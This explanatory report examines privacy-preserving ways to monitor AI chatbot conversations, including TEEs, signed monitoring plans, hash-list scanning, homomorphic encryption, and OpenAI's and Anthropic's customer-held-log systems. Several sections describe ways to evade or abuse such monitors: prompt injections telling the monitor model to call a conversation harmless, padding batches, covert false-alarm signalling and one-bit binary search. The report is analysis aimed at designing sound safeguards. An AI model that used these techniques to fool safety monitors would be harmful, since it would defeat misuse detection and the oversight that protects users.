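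*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack that interferes with the connections inside AMD's processors while the TEE is starting. The attack could read and change everything in the TEE and forge attestations. Tom's Hardware reports that it worked every time. In Intel's equivalent technology, Swidowski and colleagues found one flaw that let the server's management software take over a TEE completely and four that could leak confidential memory.

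Software attacks are worrying because the management software belongs to whoever runs the server. Manufacturers treat many of these attacks as faults and fix them, but they won't do this for the physical attacks. The fixes can be slow to reach customers. AMD dated its fixes for two vulnerabilities, Mior and Skyfall, 12 August 2026, but planned to give server makers the necessary firmware in November and December. Customers then had to get the update from them.

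Manufacturers also exclude from their threat models some leaks that need no physical access. Encryption hides the contents of memory but not which parts a program uses or when, and those patterns can reveal something about the data. Researchers built a tool called TDXRay to trace them in Intel's TEEs. In a document also titled *TDXRay*, AMD treats the techniques as already known and outside its threat model, and advises programmers to write software whose behaviour doesn't depend on secret data.

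#### Why an old chip can pretend to be up to date

The student's app needs to verify that the server has installed firmware fixes. WhatsApp's app originally relied on the firmware's self-reported version number. Trail of Bits pointed out that an attacker running old, vulnerable firmware could report a newer number. Meta now compares the number with a certificate signed by AMD.

AMD's certificate is harder to fake because each firmware version gets a different signing key. In simplified form, the chip starts with a secret root seed and hashes it repeatedly to produce a secret for each version. Version 255, the highest possible, would get the seed itself. Version 11 gets the result after 244 hashes, and version 10 gets the result after 245. Newer firmware can calculate an older version's secret by hashing its own further. The hashes can't be reversed, so an attacker who breaks version 10 can't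 sign as version 11.

In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) broke this scheme on Milan, the first generation of AMD server chips to support it. Using software alone, they ran their own code on the chip's security processor by exploiting a flaw that AMD had acknowledged in 2021 without giving technical details. They could then extract the root seed, partly because AMD had protected the chip's secret settings against reading but not writing. With the seed, an attacker can sign attestations for any version, including ones AMD has not yet released.

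AMD acknowledged the first part of the attack and published a security brief. Meta's certificate check would not catch a forgery made this way. An app could still refuse all Milan chips, or accept only chips on a list of known machines. Trail of Bits reports that physical attacks made Meta add controls over which processors to trust.

### What if the chipmaker signs a false attestation?

A chipmaker could forge an attestation without extracting a key from one of its chips. AMD uses its root key to certify the keys in its chips, so it could also certify a key it created on an ordinary computer. Whoever held that key could sign an attestation for any program, and the student's app would accept it. A government might order the chipmaker to do this, or a thief might steal the root key and do the same.

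However, a false attestation would be useless unless the forger also received the encrypted traffic, and the operator controls where that goes. For a service like WhatsApp's, AMD and Meta could read messages this way together, but usually neither could alone. Schneier considers this separation an important advantage of TEEs, because one company runs the chip and another secures it.

The separation is weaker when one company both designs the chips and runs the service. Apple launched Private Cloud Compute on servers with chips it designed, and Google uses its own AI chips in Private AI Compute. An outside observer monitors the checks Apple makes before certifying each server. This makes it riskier for Apple to make a secret exception, but users have to trust the observer, and Apple still controls the chip design.

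Outsiders can't inspect a chip for hidden flaws as easily as they can inspect published software. Shen and Qin describe AMD's security processor and the hardware around it as proprietary black boxes. Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem with using TEEs to verify AI systems.

### Is it better to trust a chip than a company?

In September 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, questioned whether trusted execution environments (TEEs) solve the privacy problem for AI in messaging apps. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) compare TEEs with end-to-end encryption, which helps provide mathematical guarantees that a messaging company can't read its users' messages. AI that runs entirely on a phone concerns them less. When the phone sends messages to a company's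 server for processing, the user depends on the TEE instead of those guarantees.

dkg, in *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, summarises a similar argument that he made for the American Civil Liberties Union. He calls the foundations of confidential cloud computing "shaky", especially against an adversary as powerful as Meta itself. Anyone who really wants AI in their chats should at least run it on their own devices, he argues. The attacks of 2025 and 2026 support his view, since several of them would be easiest for the company that runs the servers.

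Defenders of TEEs reply that the hardware still greatly reduces the number of people a user must trust. Without a TEE, anyone who can open the logs or order a search can read the student's letter. With a well-built TEE, someone has to attack the hardware, obtain a false certificate or get a spying program onto the accepted list. Trail of Bits concludes that TEEs can support private AI features if developers are rigorous about the details. It attributes the problems it found in WhatsApp's system to implementation and deployment mistakes rather than fundamental flaws in TEEs.

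Barczentewicz, in *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, adds that weak privacy is itself harmful, because someone who doesn't feel safe asking a chatbot about a worrying symptom may not ask at all. He is sympathetic to giving conversations with AI legal protection like that for conversations with a doctor or lawyer, but thinks the case for it depends on credible technical protection as well as companies' promises.

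Both sides have a good case, partly because they have different services in mind. A WhatsApp message normally has no readable copy on Meta's servers, so sending it to a TEE adds a risk. The student's chatbot provider, however, already reads everything she writes. A TEE that received the letter directly from her laptop would be a large improvement even if a determined attacker could break it, because breaking it takes skill and more people might notice. Running the model on her laptop would protect her better still, but the most capable models are much too large for that.

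## Can a monitor be tied in advance to one agreed purpose?

Attestation proves which program read the student's letter, but a provider can often change the monitor's instruction without changing the program. Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring aims to restrict the instruction too. The provider and its customer both sign a description of what the monitor may do, and a program in a TEE does only what that description allows.

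*Auditor in a box*, which describes the design in detail and accompanies a prototype, calls it "ZDR-lite", after zero data retention (ZDR). The provider still keeps the conversations, but it has no key that can decrypt them.

### How a signed plan works

Suppose the student's university and the provider agree that the provider may search for attempts to make biological weapons and for nothing else. The monitoring would then work in six steps:

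1. The university and the provider write a plan and both sign it. The plan sets out which kinds of question the provider may ask, how the program will answer them, what form the output takes and how small a group it may describe.
2. The TEE generates a pair of keys and publishes the public one with its attestation. The private key works only for that exact software on that particular chip.
3. The provider encrypts each conversation with the public key and stores only the encrypted copy.
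4. To run a search, the provider sends the TEE the signed plan, the encrypted logs and a question. An open-weight language model, which anyone can download and test, compares the question with the signed policy. If the question is out of scope, the run stops.
5. If the question is in scope, the model applies it to the decrypted conversations.
6. Ordinary code scans the result for personal details and blocks it if it describes too few people. After a last check against the policy, the provider receives the result.

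The check in step 4 would accept the question "Which conversations ask how to grow a pathogen?" but should reject "Which conversations support the opposition?" The program would record the rejection in a ledger that allows additions but no deletions. The provider would need a new plan to search for politics, and *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* requires new signatures from both sides for any such change.

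An engineer who deleted the signature check would be locked out of the logs, because the check is part of the software the chip measures and the private key works only for that software.

The check in step 4 is weaker because it depends on a language model's judgement. The provider could ask which conversations "show hostility to biosecurity rules". The model might classify this as a question about bioweapons, although it would mostly identify people with political opinions. The plan could instead list the exact wording of every permitted question, but then the provider would need the university's signature each time attackers changed their methods.

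There is a larger gap before step 3. Unless the chatbot also runs in a TEE, the provider can save a readable copy of the letter before encrypting the official one. *Auditor in a box* acknowledges that its system can prove that the agreed monitoring happens but can't by itself prove that no other monitoring does.

The proposed remedy is an outside evaluator, such as a METR employee, who would work inside the company with access to its data and some of its code, and would turn the most useful questions into automatic checks. The evaluator would return regularly to confirm that the checks were still connected to the live service and to look for new problems. This could work well, but the protection against a second copy would then be procedural.

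### Agreeing on a plan and disputing a flag

Negotiating a plan is like negotiating a contract, in that one side writes a draft and the two sides take turns editing it. But neither side can tell from the wording alone how a language model will apply the plan to conversations nobody has seen yet. The prototype's builders have therefore made a tool that shows how different prompts trade missed cases against false alarms. They also want an editor that works like a shared online document. A university with lawyers and computer scientists could probably negotiate this way, but a small business might sign whatever the provider sent.

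The monitor will also make mistakes. If it flagged the student's question about bacteria, the university could appeal within a set time in one of two ways. It could correct an error in the data, such as a typing mistake that turned a harmless word into a dangerous one, and run the check again. Or it could propose a second question whose answer would clear her, such as whether the conversation concerns a named practical on her course. The program would evaluate the appeal inside the TEE under signed instructions, so neither side could use the appeal to extract more data or widen the search.

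*Auditor in a box* seems too optimistic in arguing that the process can resolve "basically any dispute" because a wrongly flagged party will always have evidence that clears it. The student may have asked about bacteria out of curiosity, which no document can prove. The paper's argument would allow the monitor to be oversensitive, but each extra false alarm would give someone at the university work to do, and possibly a reason to read her conversation.

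A dishonest customer could use appeals to learn how to evade the monitor, by resubmitting slightly altered text until the flag disappeared. To expose this, the program would publish a record of every appeal. A cheat's record would show a long run of rejections, unlike the occasional correction expected from an honest customer. For each successful appeal, the program would add a summary of a few words, such as "Corrected a misspelled name." These summaries are useful, but they are an output that the one-bit limit on search results does not cover.

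### Text that tricks the monitor

Prompt injection, which the CLIOPATRA attackers used against copies of Clio, is a threat here too. Someone planning an attack could add a line to a conversation telling the model to classify it as harmless. An open-weight model makes this easier, because the attacker can test different lines on an identical copy until one works.

*Auditor in a box* suggests approving several models in the plan and letting the TEE pick one at random for each run, so that an injection would have to fool them all. Each side could also add its own secret injection detector. The other side couldn't practise against a detector it had never seen, and the detector could return only a very small amount of information.

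The secret detector partly defeats the purpose of the plan, because it reads the university's conversations and sends the provider a signal, yet the university can't inspect it. If the provider built it to signal "injection" whenever it found political content, the university would see a run of false alarms and might not work out why.

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a system in which a language model in a trusted execution environment answers an outsider's questions about private files, such as a company's source code, with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The model has to read the files, so it can't avoid any malicious instructions in them, and Rowstron accepts that some of these prompt injections will succeed. The system hashes every file before the audit starts and builds a signed record of everything the model reads, so a company that cheats leaves proof that others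 can use against it in court.

That threat could deter a university or a software company, which has a reputation and assets to lose, but it would do little to deter a criminal using a stolen login.

In a comment under *Auditor in a box*, a reader proposes a closed model that attackers can't practise on. The reader also warns that the model's maker could have it raise a false alarm as a coded message whenever it detected something of interest, and a successful appeal would come too late to take the message back. To guard against this, the reader suggests using five models from firms in five countries and releasing a result only if a majority agree, so that at least three would have to collude.

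### What the prototype shows

The prototype runs example plans from start to finish in a real TEE, rented from Tinfoil, a company that hosts confidential computing. Outsiders can read the source code and confirm that the running software matches it. In the worked example, a user uploads her own chats, and a fictional company, OpenBrain, may ask only what share of them are about work and what share are personal. OpenBrain receives the totals but none of the text of the chats.

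The demonstration is not yet secure. Anyone can sign in as both parties and see both sides' data, and a restart may erase the plans. The builders also say ordinary users would find it hard to use. Nobody with a real motive to break the system has tried, so the demonstration shows that the parts can work together, but not that they would withstand a determined provider.

A provider might, for example, get around the minimum group size for reporting, which is three in the worked example. The encryption key is public, so a provider that could choose what went into each batch could add two invented personal chats to one real chat. The program would then report a group of three personal chats only if the real one was personal too. The CLIOPATRA attacker did much the same with 49 planted chats. In another comment, the same reader points towards a defence by saying that the TEE should collect data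 directly from the data centre, because parties that submit their own data can tamper with it.

### What can one bit reveal?

The last step in the plan offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on the language model. Ordinary code can block all output except a single yes or no, so even an injection that took complete control of the model could get no more than one bit out of the TEE in each run.

One bit is too small to hold the student's letter, but it can record whether the student supports the opposition. If the provider checked 10,000 people this way, one per run, it would have a list of who supports the opposition. The answers would fit in 1,250 bytes, less than a page of text.

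A provider can also use yes-or-no questions to find a person whose name it doesn't know. Suppose a newspaper prints a leaked memo that someone polished with a chatbot, and a government wants to identify that person. The provider could ask whether the person's account is in the first half of its list, then whether it is in the first half of the remaining accounts, and so on. Each answer halves the number of suspects. Twenty questions would be enough to find one account among a million, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576.

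Rowstron describes the same problem for a secret key, where an attacker who asks for one bit at a time can recover a key of *L* bits in *L* questions. He proposes limiting how much a session can reveal. His system has four possible answers, so each answer reveals at most two bits and a session of 40 questions can reveal at most 80 bits.

That is a strong limit on stealing a 256-bit key or a program's source code, but people's secrets are often much smaller. Forty questions could reveal the party allegiance of 40 people, or find two leakers among a million accounts. The budget applies to only one session, so someone also has to limit the number of sessions. In Rowstron's design, the owner of the data sets the budget, which gives the owner a reason to keep it low.

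Cryptographers use a stricter standard for private messaging. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) explains that end-to-end encryption should prevent outsiders from learning anything about a message's content, even its first letter or whether it contains a particular word. By that standard, a monitor that reports even one bit about a message breaks confidentiality, and whether the breach is acceptable depends on what the bit means.

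A useful plan would therefore limit the questions, the targets, the number of runs and the size of the answer. Each limit also makes legitimate monitoring harder.

| Limit | Misuse it prevents | Cost to the safety team |
|---|---|---|
| One bit per run | Copying out a letter | Staff can't see what caused an alarm |
| Fixed wording for every question | Asking about politics | New kinds of misuse require a new signature |
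| No searches by name or account, and no batches chosen by the provider | Checking one person, or halving a list of suspects | Staff can't follow up on a known suspect |
| Fixed number of runs | Building a list of 10,000 people | The budget could run out during an attack |

The program also has to keep a count of the runs it has allowed. If a restart erased its records, as it may in the prototype, the provider could reset the count to zero by restarting the program.

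A provider that finds a bioweapons plot eventually has to identify the account. The plan could require a second procedure, with more signatures, to identify an account after an anonymous search finds something. That would preserve most of the protection for everyone else, but it would slow down an urgent case.

### Who signs for consumers?

The university can read a plan, reject it and take its money elsewhere, but a student who uses a free chatbot at home can't negotiate. In the prototype's worked example, an individual user agrees a plan with OpenBrain, but a service with hundreds of millions of users can't negotiate with each one. The student's app would probably sign for her when she clicked "accept", and the provider, which writes the app, would in effect control both signatures.

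Someone else could sign on her behalf. A data protection regulator has legal authority and expertise, but a government that wants to find its critics may be able to pressure it. A consumer group or digital rights charity would be more independent of the government, but it might lack the staff to review frequent changes, and it would be less independent if the provider paid for the work. Requiring signatures from several such bodies in different countries would make it harder for anyone to control all the signers, for the same reason that splitting a key helps.

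Publishing the plan would add a different kind of protection. If every user's app refused any plan missing from a public log, the provider couldn't secretly apply a special plan to one journalist. Newspapers and researchers could read the plan even if most users never did.

None of this would fix unequal bargaining power. A provider could require customers to accept a plan that permits searches for "any violation of our policies, as amended". The TEE would enforce that plan exactly, so the provider could later search for political speech by banning it in its policies.

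Separate plans also conflict with cross-account monitoring like Brown and colleagues'. All the customers would have to accept one plan and let the same TEE read their logs, and if one customer refused, the monitoring would have a gap.

### Apple's plan to scan photos

A monitor that looks only for items on a fixed list does not depend on how a language model interprets a policy. Apple announced the best-known example in August 2021, a system that would check photos on iPhones in the United States for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud.

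The system used a perceptual hash, which Apple called NeuralHash. Unlike an ordinary hash, it usually stays the same when someone resizes or compresses a picture. Each phone would hold a scrambled list of hashes of known abuse images, compare each photo with the list, and attach an encrypted voucher containing the result. The cryptography prevented the phone from determining whether a photo matched, and Apple from learning anything about photos that didn't.

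Apple also couldn't open the matching vouchers until an account had about 30 of them, because each matching photo supplied only one share of the key needed to open them. An Apple employee would then look at low-resolution copies of the matching photos and, if they showed abuse, report the user to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US clearing house for such reports.

The threshold made accidental accusations very unlikely. Apple assumed that one innocent photo in a million would match by mistake. At that rate, a user with 100,000 photos would have about a 10% chance of at least one false match, but the chance of 30 false matches would be far below Apple's target of one in a trillion per account each year.

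Those figures covered only accidental matches. Within two weeks, researchers had extracted a version of NeuralHash from existing iPhones and deliberately produced different images with the same hash. Apple replied that this was not the final version and that a second, secret hash on its servers would catch such images.

The more serious objection was that someone could change the list. Nothing in the cryptography limited the list to images of child abuse. If a government made Apple add a protest poster or a banned cartoon, the phones would search for that too. Users couldn't tell, because the list contained only scrambled numbers.

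Apple answered in *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features*, published that August. The list would contain only hashes supplied by at least two child protection organisations under different governments, so that no single government could add an image. Every iPhone worldwide would carry the same list, and Apple would publish a hash of it so that users and auditors could check whether a phone had a different version. Apple employees would review matches before reporting anyone. Apple also promised to refuse government demands to add other material.

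The published hash was the only technical safeguard, and it proved that everyone had the same list without showing what was on it. The other protections depended on two organisations and Apple's reviewers resisting pressure. They would have made a secret change considerably harder, but a government with power over Apple could have demanded an open change.

More than 90 civil society groups urged Apple to abandon the plan. Apple postponed it in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. The Heat Initiative, a child safety group, wanted the scanning restored. In a 2023 letter to the group, Apple's Erik Neuenschwander accepted much of the critics' case, writing that scanning for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance".

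### How could cryptography fix the list?

Two Princeton researchers, Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer, had already designed a similar system for encrypted messages, hoping to help find child abuse material. Their 2021 paper, *Identifying Harmful Media in End-to-End Encrypted Communication*, described the system and warned readers about it. They ended up calling the technology dangerous, and explained in *The Washington Post* that August that a service could use any list it liked without its users knowing.

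*Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (2023), a later paper by Sarah Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, proposed three ways for the public to check the list. Outside groups can certify cryptographically that they approved the list. The service can prove that a particular lawful image is not on it without revealing the list's contents. And users eventually receive a notice if the system wrongly matched one of their images.

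The second of these would let a campaign group ask for proof that its poster wasn't on the list, and a service that had added the poster couldn't produce a valid proof. But the group has to think of the right image to ask about. Certification covers the whole list but depends on groups that examine illegal images, which few organisations may lawfully hold. Scheffler and her colleagues acknowledged that technology alone can't fully settle whether to trust a list.

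Pre-constrained encryption builds the limit into the key. Normally, whoever holds an encryption system's master key can decrypt everything. In *Pre-Constrained Encryption* (2022), Prabhanjan Ananth and three co-authors proposed that a system's creators restrict what the master key can decrypt when they set up the system. James Bartusek and colleagues applied the idea to messaging in *End-to-End Secure Messaging with Traceability Only for Illegal Content* (2023). Starting from Apple's design, they built a system in which a service can trace who first sent an item on a predefined list but learns nothing about other messages, even if the service is malicious.

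A service that wanted to add the poster would have to create new keys for a new list and get users' apps to accept them. That makes the change much easier to detect than a swapped file on a server. Someone must still decide who may approve the first list, and most of the benefit would be lost if apps accepted new keys automatically.

### Why is a concept harder to fix than a list?

A list has a definite number of entries, and an image either matches one or doesn't. Everyone who runs the same comparison gets the same answer. A single published hash of the list can reveal whether any entry has since been changed.

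The conversations that count as "bioweapon synthesis" can't all be listed in advance, because their number is unlimited and many haven't been written yet. A language model therefore has to classify each conversation. A hash can fix the policy and the model, but not how the model will classify, for example, a question about storing bacteria.

Rowstron's tests suggest how unstable such judgements can be. His system examined the code behind 21 computer science papers and answered five questions about each. He then repeated the tests with the wrong paper attached to each set of code. The system correctly rejected every mismatched pair. But three of the questions concerned only the code, such as whether it looked like a prototype or a finished product. Although the code was the same, 18 of the 63 answers to these questions changed. Rowstron found that these were mostly borderline cases, which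 are also the cases people would argue over in a monitoring policy.

His tests only simulated the TEE, and they sent parts of the code over the internet to a commercial model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview. A smaller open model running inside a TEE would keep the data private but might judge less well.

Lists catch only material that someone has already found and recorded, which is a serious drawback for AI monitoring. They could help a provider detect known abuse images that users upload, or exact copies of known malware. They would miss new instructions for making a weapon, and a model can easily reword old ones. Providers that want to catch new misuse therefore have to let a model judge whether content fits a concept, and accept that outsiders can verify the monitor's scope less precisely.

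### What does fully encrypted monitoring cost?

Fully homomorphic encryption would let a language model judge encrypted text without a TEE, so users would not have to trust a chipmaker. This kind of encryption has become much faster. On 30 November 2026, the Belgian-American company Belfort released a preview of Bel-0, a language model that runs entirely on encrypted data (De Poorter, 2026, *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*). Bel-0 uses Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on eight Nvidia B200 chips.

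Belfort's *Current limitations* gives Bel-0's speed as 1.7 tokens per second, about eight times that of the system cited in *OpenPcc*. At that speed, a 400-word letter would take about five minutes instead of 45, but it would exceed Bel-0's limit of 513 tokens per request, of which the prompt may take up 128. Bel-0 serves one user at a time. Belfort estimates that if several users shared one chip, a dollar would buy 2,800 tokens, or about $357 per million. Each user with their own key would also have to upload about 45 gigabytes of supporting keys once.

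*Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026) explains why running a language model on encrypted data takes so much computation. The model needs long chains of multiplications, and in the main encryption scheme for this work, each one uses up part of a fixed allowance. When the allowance runs out, the computer has to refresh the encrypted data, which is extremely slow. Some of the model's other operations have no direct encrypted equivalent, so programmers approximate them with more multiplications. Lim and colleagues judged existing systems "far from practical deployment". Bel-0 comes closer to practical use for short tasks, and Belfort hopes to make encrypted AI cheaper than running a model in-house by 2029.

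Homomorphic encryption wouldn't solve the monitoring problem alone, even if it took little compute. Only the user can decrypt Bel-0's answers, so only she could decrypt the verdict of a monitor built the same way. Her app would have to decrypt the verdict and pass it on, and a criminal could alter the app to report that everything was fine.

The provider could also cheat, because Bel-0, as Belfort acknowledges, offers no proof that the server ran the right computation. A provider could replace the question about weapons with one about politics, and the student's app would decrypt the answer and send it back without being able to interpret it. Tying the monitor to one purpose would require proof of which question the server processed, and that would take more computing.

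### Does private monitoring make wider monitoring easier?

Some critics oppose this kind of system even if it works perfectly. One reader, commenting on Gloria Z's post, compares such a system to proposals to keep children off parts of the internet while preserving privacy. The reader argues that agencies that want to spy on everyone overwhelm the people who sincerely care about privacy, and that little separates monitoring that preserves privacy from monitoring that destroys it. Another reader points out that companies have used secure hardware for decades to restrict what customers can do with their own devices.

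Apple's experience supports this concern. Once every phone could compare photos with a list, a government would only have needed a longer list to widen the search, and Apple could no longer have said that it had no means of searching. A signed plan might similarly make monitoring easier to expand, because widening the plan would take two signatures, while building a monitoring system from nothing takes money, time and a public explanation. The promise of privacy could also make the initial monitoring easier to accept.

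A third reader replies that people already tell Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok about their personal lives. This reader argues that their only protection from misuse is that managers have to worry about whistleblowers. The reader leaves out contracts, regulators and courts, but is right that people already share this information. Gloria Z counts the loss of privacy in the name of AI governance among the worst possible failures, and she hopes that the same hardware can provide both privacy and proof.

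Who is right depends on what the new system replaces. The student's provider already stores her letter where its staff can search it, so encrypting the logs and tying searches to a signed plan would reduce what the provider could do. A law firm with ZDR has no stored conversations, so ZDR-lite would create an archive, and *Auditor in a box* acknowledges that poor security could expose it. The firm would therefore have less privacy than it has now, even under a plan identical to the one that gives the student more.

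## What changes when the customer holds the logs and the keys?

OpenAI and Anthropic have each designed a system that keeps conversations long enough to compare them but gives the business customer control of the archive. The dispute over Anthropic's 30-day rule led to both systems. In the student's case, her university would control the stored copy of her letter. The provider's software would still read the letter, but its employees normally would never see it.

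### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's older checks for customers with zero data retention (ZDR) assess each exchange separately, while Private Safety Processing compares related exchanges. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* relays an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then asks in another conversation about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Either conversation could be ordinary research, but together they may point to a planned attack.

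For ZDR customers, the conversations stay on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing a version that stores them on its own servers, encrypted with the customer's keys. In both versions, automated systems search for patterns. When they find one, OpenAI receives a safety signal that gives the category and severity of the problem but not the conversation. OpenAI uses this signal to decide whether to act against the account. The customer gets the full alert and investigates it in its own records.

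A customer can appeal OpenAI's decision by sending the company relevant material. To clear the student, her university might therefore have to hand over the conversation that the system was built to keep from OpenAI's staff. She couldn't easily appeal herself, because the university holds the records and the contract. Tetali lists appeals among the unsolved challenges of such designs.

OpenAI planned to start the rollout in September 2026 and publish a technical white paper the same month. Bloomberg named Microsoft and Databricks among the early testers, according to The Next Web. By early December, it was unclear how far the rollout had gone, and the paper did not appear to be public. Without it, outsiders can't judge how the software links conversations or what stops employees from reading the text it processes.

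### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) consists of three options that a customer turns on separately: storing the monitoring data in its own cloud account, encrypting data with its own key, and having Anthropic rely entirely on automated review. A university that has turned on only one of these could truthfully tell students that it uses EFS.

Anthropic's software examines a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, including work on cyberattacks or biological weapons and the use of stolen logins. It sends flags directly to the customer, whose own staff interpret them.

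The arrangement works particularly well for handling stolen logins, because a university's security team can ask the account's owner whether she wrote the prompts. But the customer now has to provide staff to review alerts, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. If a university's students had 50,000 conversations a day and the monitor wrongly flagged one in a thousand, the staff would have 50 false alarms to check every day.

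Sending warnings to the customer works badly if the customer is the suspect, because a front company set up to write malware would receive the warning about itself. The EFS announcement does not specify what signal, if any, Anthropic receives in such a case. Under its existing ZDR agreements, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its rules, and it may well do the same here. OpenAI's design deals with this problem more clearly because OpenAI gets its own signal.

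Help Net Security also notes that Anthropic has not disclosed the length of the rolling window, which matters because an attacker could space out the steps of an attack. Suppose the window were 30 days and the monitor raised a flag only after five related steps. An attacker who took one step every eight days would never have more than four in the window. A twelve-step attack would take 88 days, which might be too slow for a criminal but acceptable to an intelligence service.

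EFS seems to be further along than OpenAI's system. Anthropic announced on 23 November that ZDR with EFS was in beta. Organisations have to apply, and according to Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, completing the form does not guarantee access.

| | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the logs are | The customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's servers in a planned version | The customer's cloud account, if it chooses that option |
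| Who controls the keys | The customer | The customer, if it chooses that option |
| What reads the text | Automated systems | Automated systems |
| What reaches the provider | Category and severity | Not specified in the announcement |
| What reaches the customer | The full alert | The flag |
| Who reviews a flag | The customer, while OpenAI decides on enforcement from the signal | The customer, if it chooses fully automated review by Anthropic |
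| How to appeal | The customer sends OpenAI relevant material | The announcement describes no procedure |
| Progress | Early customers were testing it in August; later progress is unclear | In beta since November |

The beta also has gaps. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains which features EFS covers when customers connect directly to Anthropic's service. EFS does not cover the separate file-storage feature, so if a programmer at the university uploads coursework through it, Anthropic keeps the file until somebody deletes it or it expires. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the system to block such a request, so the programmer might not realise that the file isn't covered.

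### Who can use a key the customer controls?

OpenAI promises that its personnel have no copy of the customer's keys, but this doesn't rule out its software reading the text. Detection software needs readable text because analysing text while it is encrypted is still far too slow for this job.

Customer-controlled keys in cloud services usually work like this:

1. The provider's software encrypts a conversation with a new key, called a data key.
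2. A key service in the customer's cloud account encrypts the data key under the customer's master key. The software stores the result beside the conversation.
3. To read the conversation later, the software asks the key service to decrypt the data key. The service does so as long as the customer's settings allow it.

The master key never leaves the key service, but the provider's software still gets the text. While the permission is on, the university in effect consents to every reading in advance. An engineer who changed the detection software could use the same permission to copy the student's letter.

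Some business customers receive access transparency logs, which record when an employee opens their content. Each entry gives the employee's team and one of a fixed set of reasons, but not the employee's name. Entries can take two business days to arrive, according to Anthropic's *Access Transparency*. Anthropic is also testing a signed log that would let customers check whether anyone has altered the entries. The logs don't include automated reading, so if the university's log is empty, no employee has looked at the student's letter, but software may have read it many times.

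Other records fill part of this gap. Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?* says that the customer's cloud provider will log every operation Anthropic performs with the key. But Anthropic's systems keep keys in memory for short periods, so one logged operation may cover several reads. A customer that stores the data itself can also check its cloud bill, since Anthropic warns that cloud companies will charge for reading the data and for moving it out of the account. The charge for moving data suggests that Anthropic's software copies the text elsewhere to analyse it.

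If Anthropic suddenly reread a month of conversations, a careful university might notice the traffic, but it would not know what the software had searched for. Anthropic could also avoid the archive by checking each new prompt as it arrived, since its servers have to decrypt the prompt to answer it.

### Who chooses what the software looks for?

The provider runs the detection in both systems. Munish Kumar Sharma, head of information security at the bank Wells Fargo, said in a customer testimonial that Anthropic published with its announcement, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

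Large customers had some influence over the design. Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, whose members include the security chiefs of the largest US banks, worked with Anthropic on what automated review may access and when a person may look. A university is unlikely to have as much influence. In their announcements, neither company offers customers a copy of the detection rules or the right to approve changes to them, as a signed monitoring plan would.

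An attacker who had the rules could practise getting past them, which is a decent reason to keep them secret. But secrecy also makes it harder for a customer to notice if someone has changed a rule from flagging "bioweapon synthesis" to flagging "political affiliation".

Sending alerts to the customer helps reveal changes to the monitoring rules. If the provider changed the rules carelessly, the university would start receiving alerts about letters to members of parliament and would ask why. To hide the change, the provider would have to record the political alerts for itself without sending them to the university. That would take deliberate deception, and several employees might have to know about it. The university would still have no way to check that it had received every alert the software produced.

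### What can a category and a severity reveal?

A label can expose a secret without including any of the conversation. For example, when a client is attacked, lawyers at a firm that advises companies after cyberattacks might paste pieces of malware into the model to understand what happened. The monitor then sends the provider the label "cyber, high". The provider knows which firm the label came from and when, so it could infer that one of the firm's clients may have been attacked.

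Suppose, for illustration, that the firm takes on a newly attacked client in 1% of weeks, and that the monitor sends a signal in 60% of those weeks and 2% of ordinary ones. One signal then raises the odds that the firm has taken on such a client thirtyfold (60 ÷ 2), from 1:99 to 30:99, a probability of about 23%. If the lawyers are busy with the same case for a second week and the monitor signals again, the probability rises to about 90%. Somebody at the provider could learn about an attack before the client's shareholders did.

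A provider could reduce this risk by deleting labels quickly, delaying minor ones, or using broad categories. However, a category as broad as "serious misuse" would give enforcement staff very little guidance on what to do next.

Labels reveal more when they identify a person. In October 2026 Anthropic introduced user profiles, which let a business specify which of its own customers each request is for. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Anthropic can then restrict or ban one of those customers instead of the whole business. This is fairer to everyone else, but it lets flags build up against an individual. The profiles fall outside ZDR, and Anthropic keeps them until the business deletes them, although they contain no prompts or answers.

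### What does an employer gain?

The provider's employees lose routine access to stored conversations, while the customer's managers may gain it. Access by managers is the more immediate concern for most workers. An engineer who asks a chatbot how to report a safety problem to a regulator probably has more to fear from the head of her own department than from a reviewer at the provider.

It isn't clear how easily a customer can browse the archive that EFS creates. Anthropic calls the contents "Sealed Safety Data", which may mean they are packaged for its detection software. Employers on the Claude Enterprise plan can instead use Anthropic's Compliance API, which lets their own software retrieve records of how staff use Claude.

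Anthropic's updates in autumn 2026 show how much those records contain. The Compliance API can return chats and documents written in Claude, and it covers sessions in Excel, PowerPoint, Word and Outlook. Since October, it can also return the standing instructions each employee has saved for Claude, which may mention a disability, a health condition or an upcoming job interview.

Transcripts of sessions run locally on employees' machines, in tools such as Claude Code, are kept for six years by default, according to Anthropic. The employer can set a different period, and the Compliance API does not capture local sessions under zero data retention (ZDR).

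Employers can also connect the records to programs that look for "insider risk", meaning employees who might steal data or otherwise harm the company. Anthropic lists several, including Above Security, which offers automated investigations of how people across an organisation use Claude and describes its product as privacy-preserving. A flag that the AI company's software raised to catch bioweapons could end up in the same system as the employer's evidence for disciplinary hearings.

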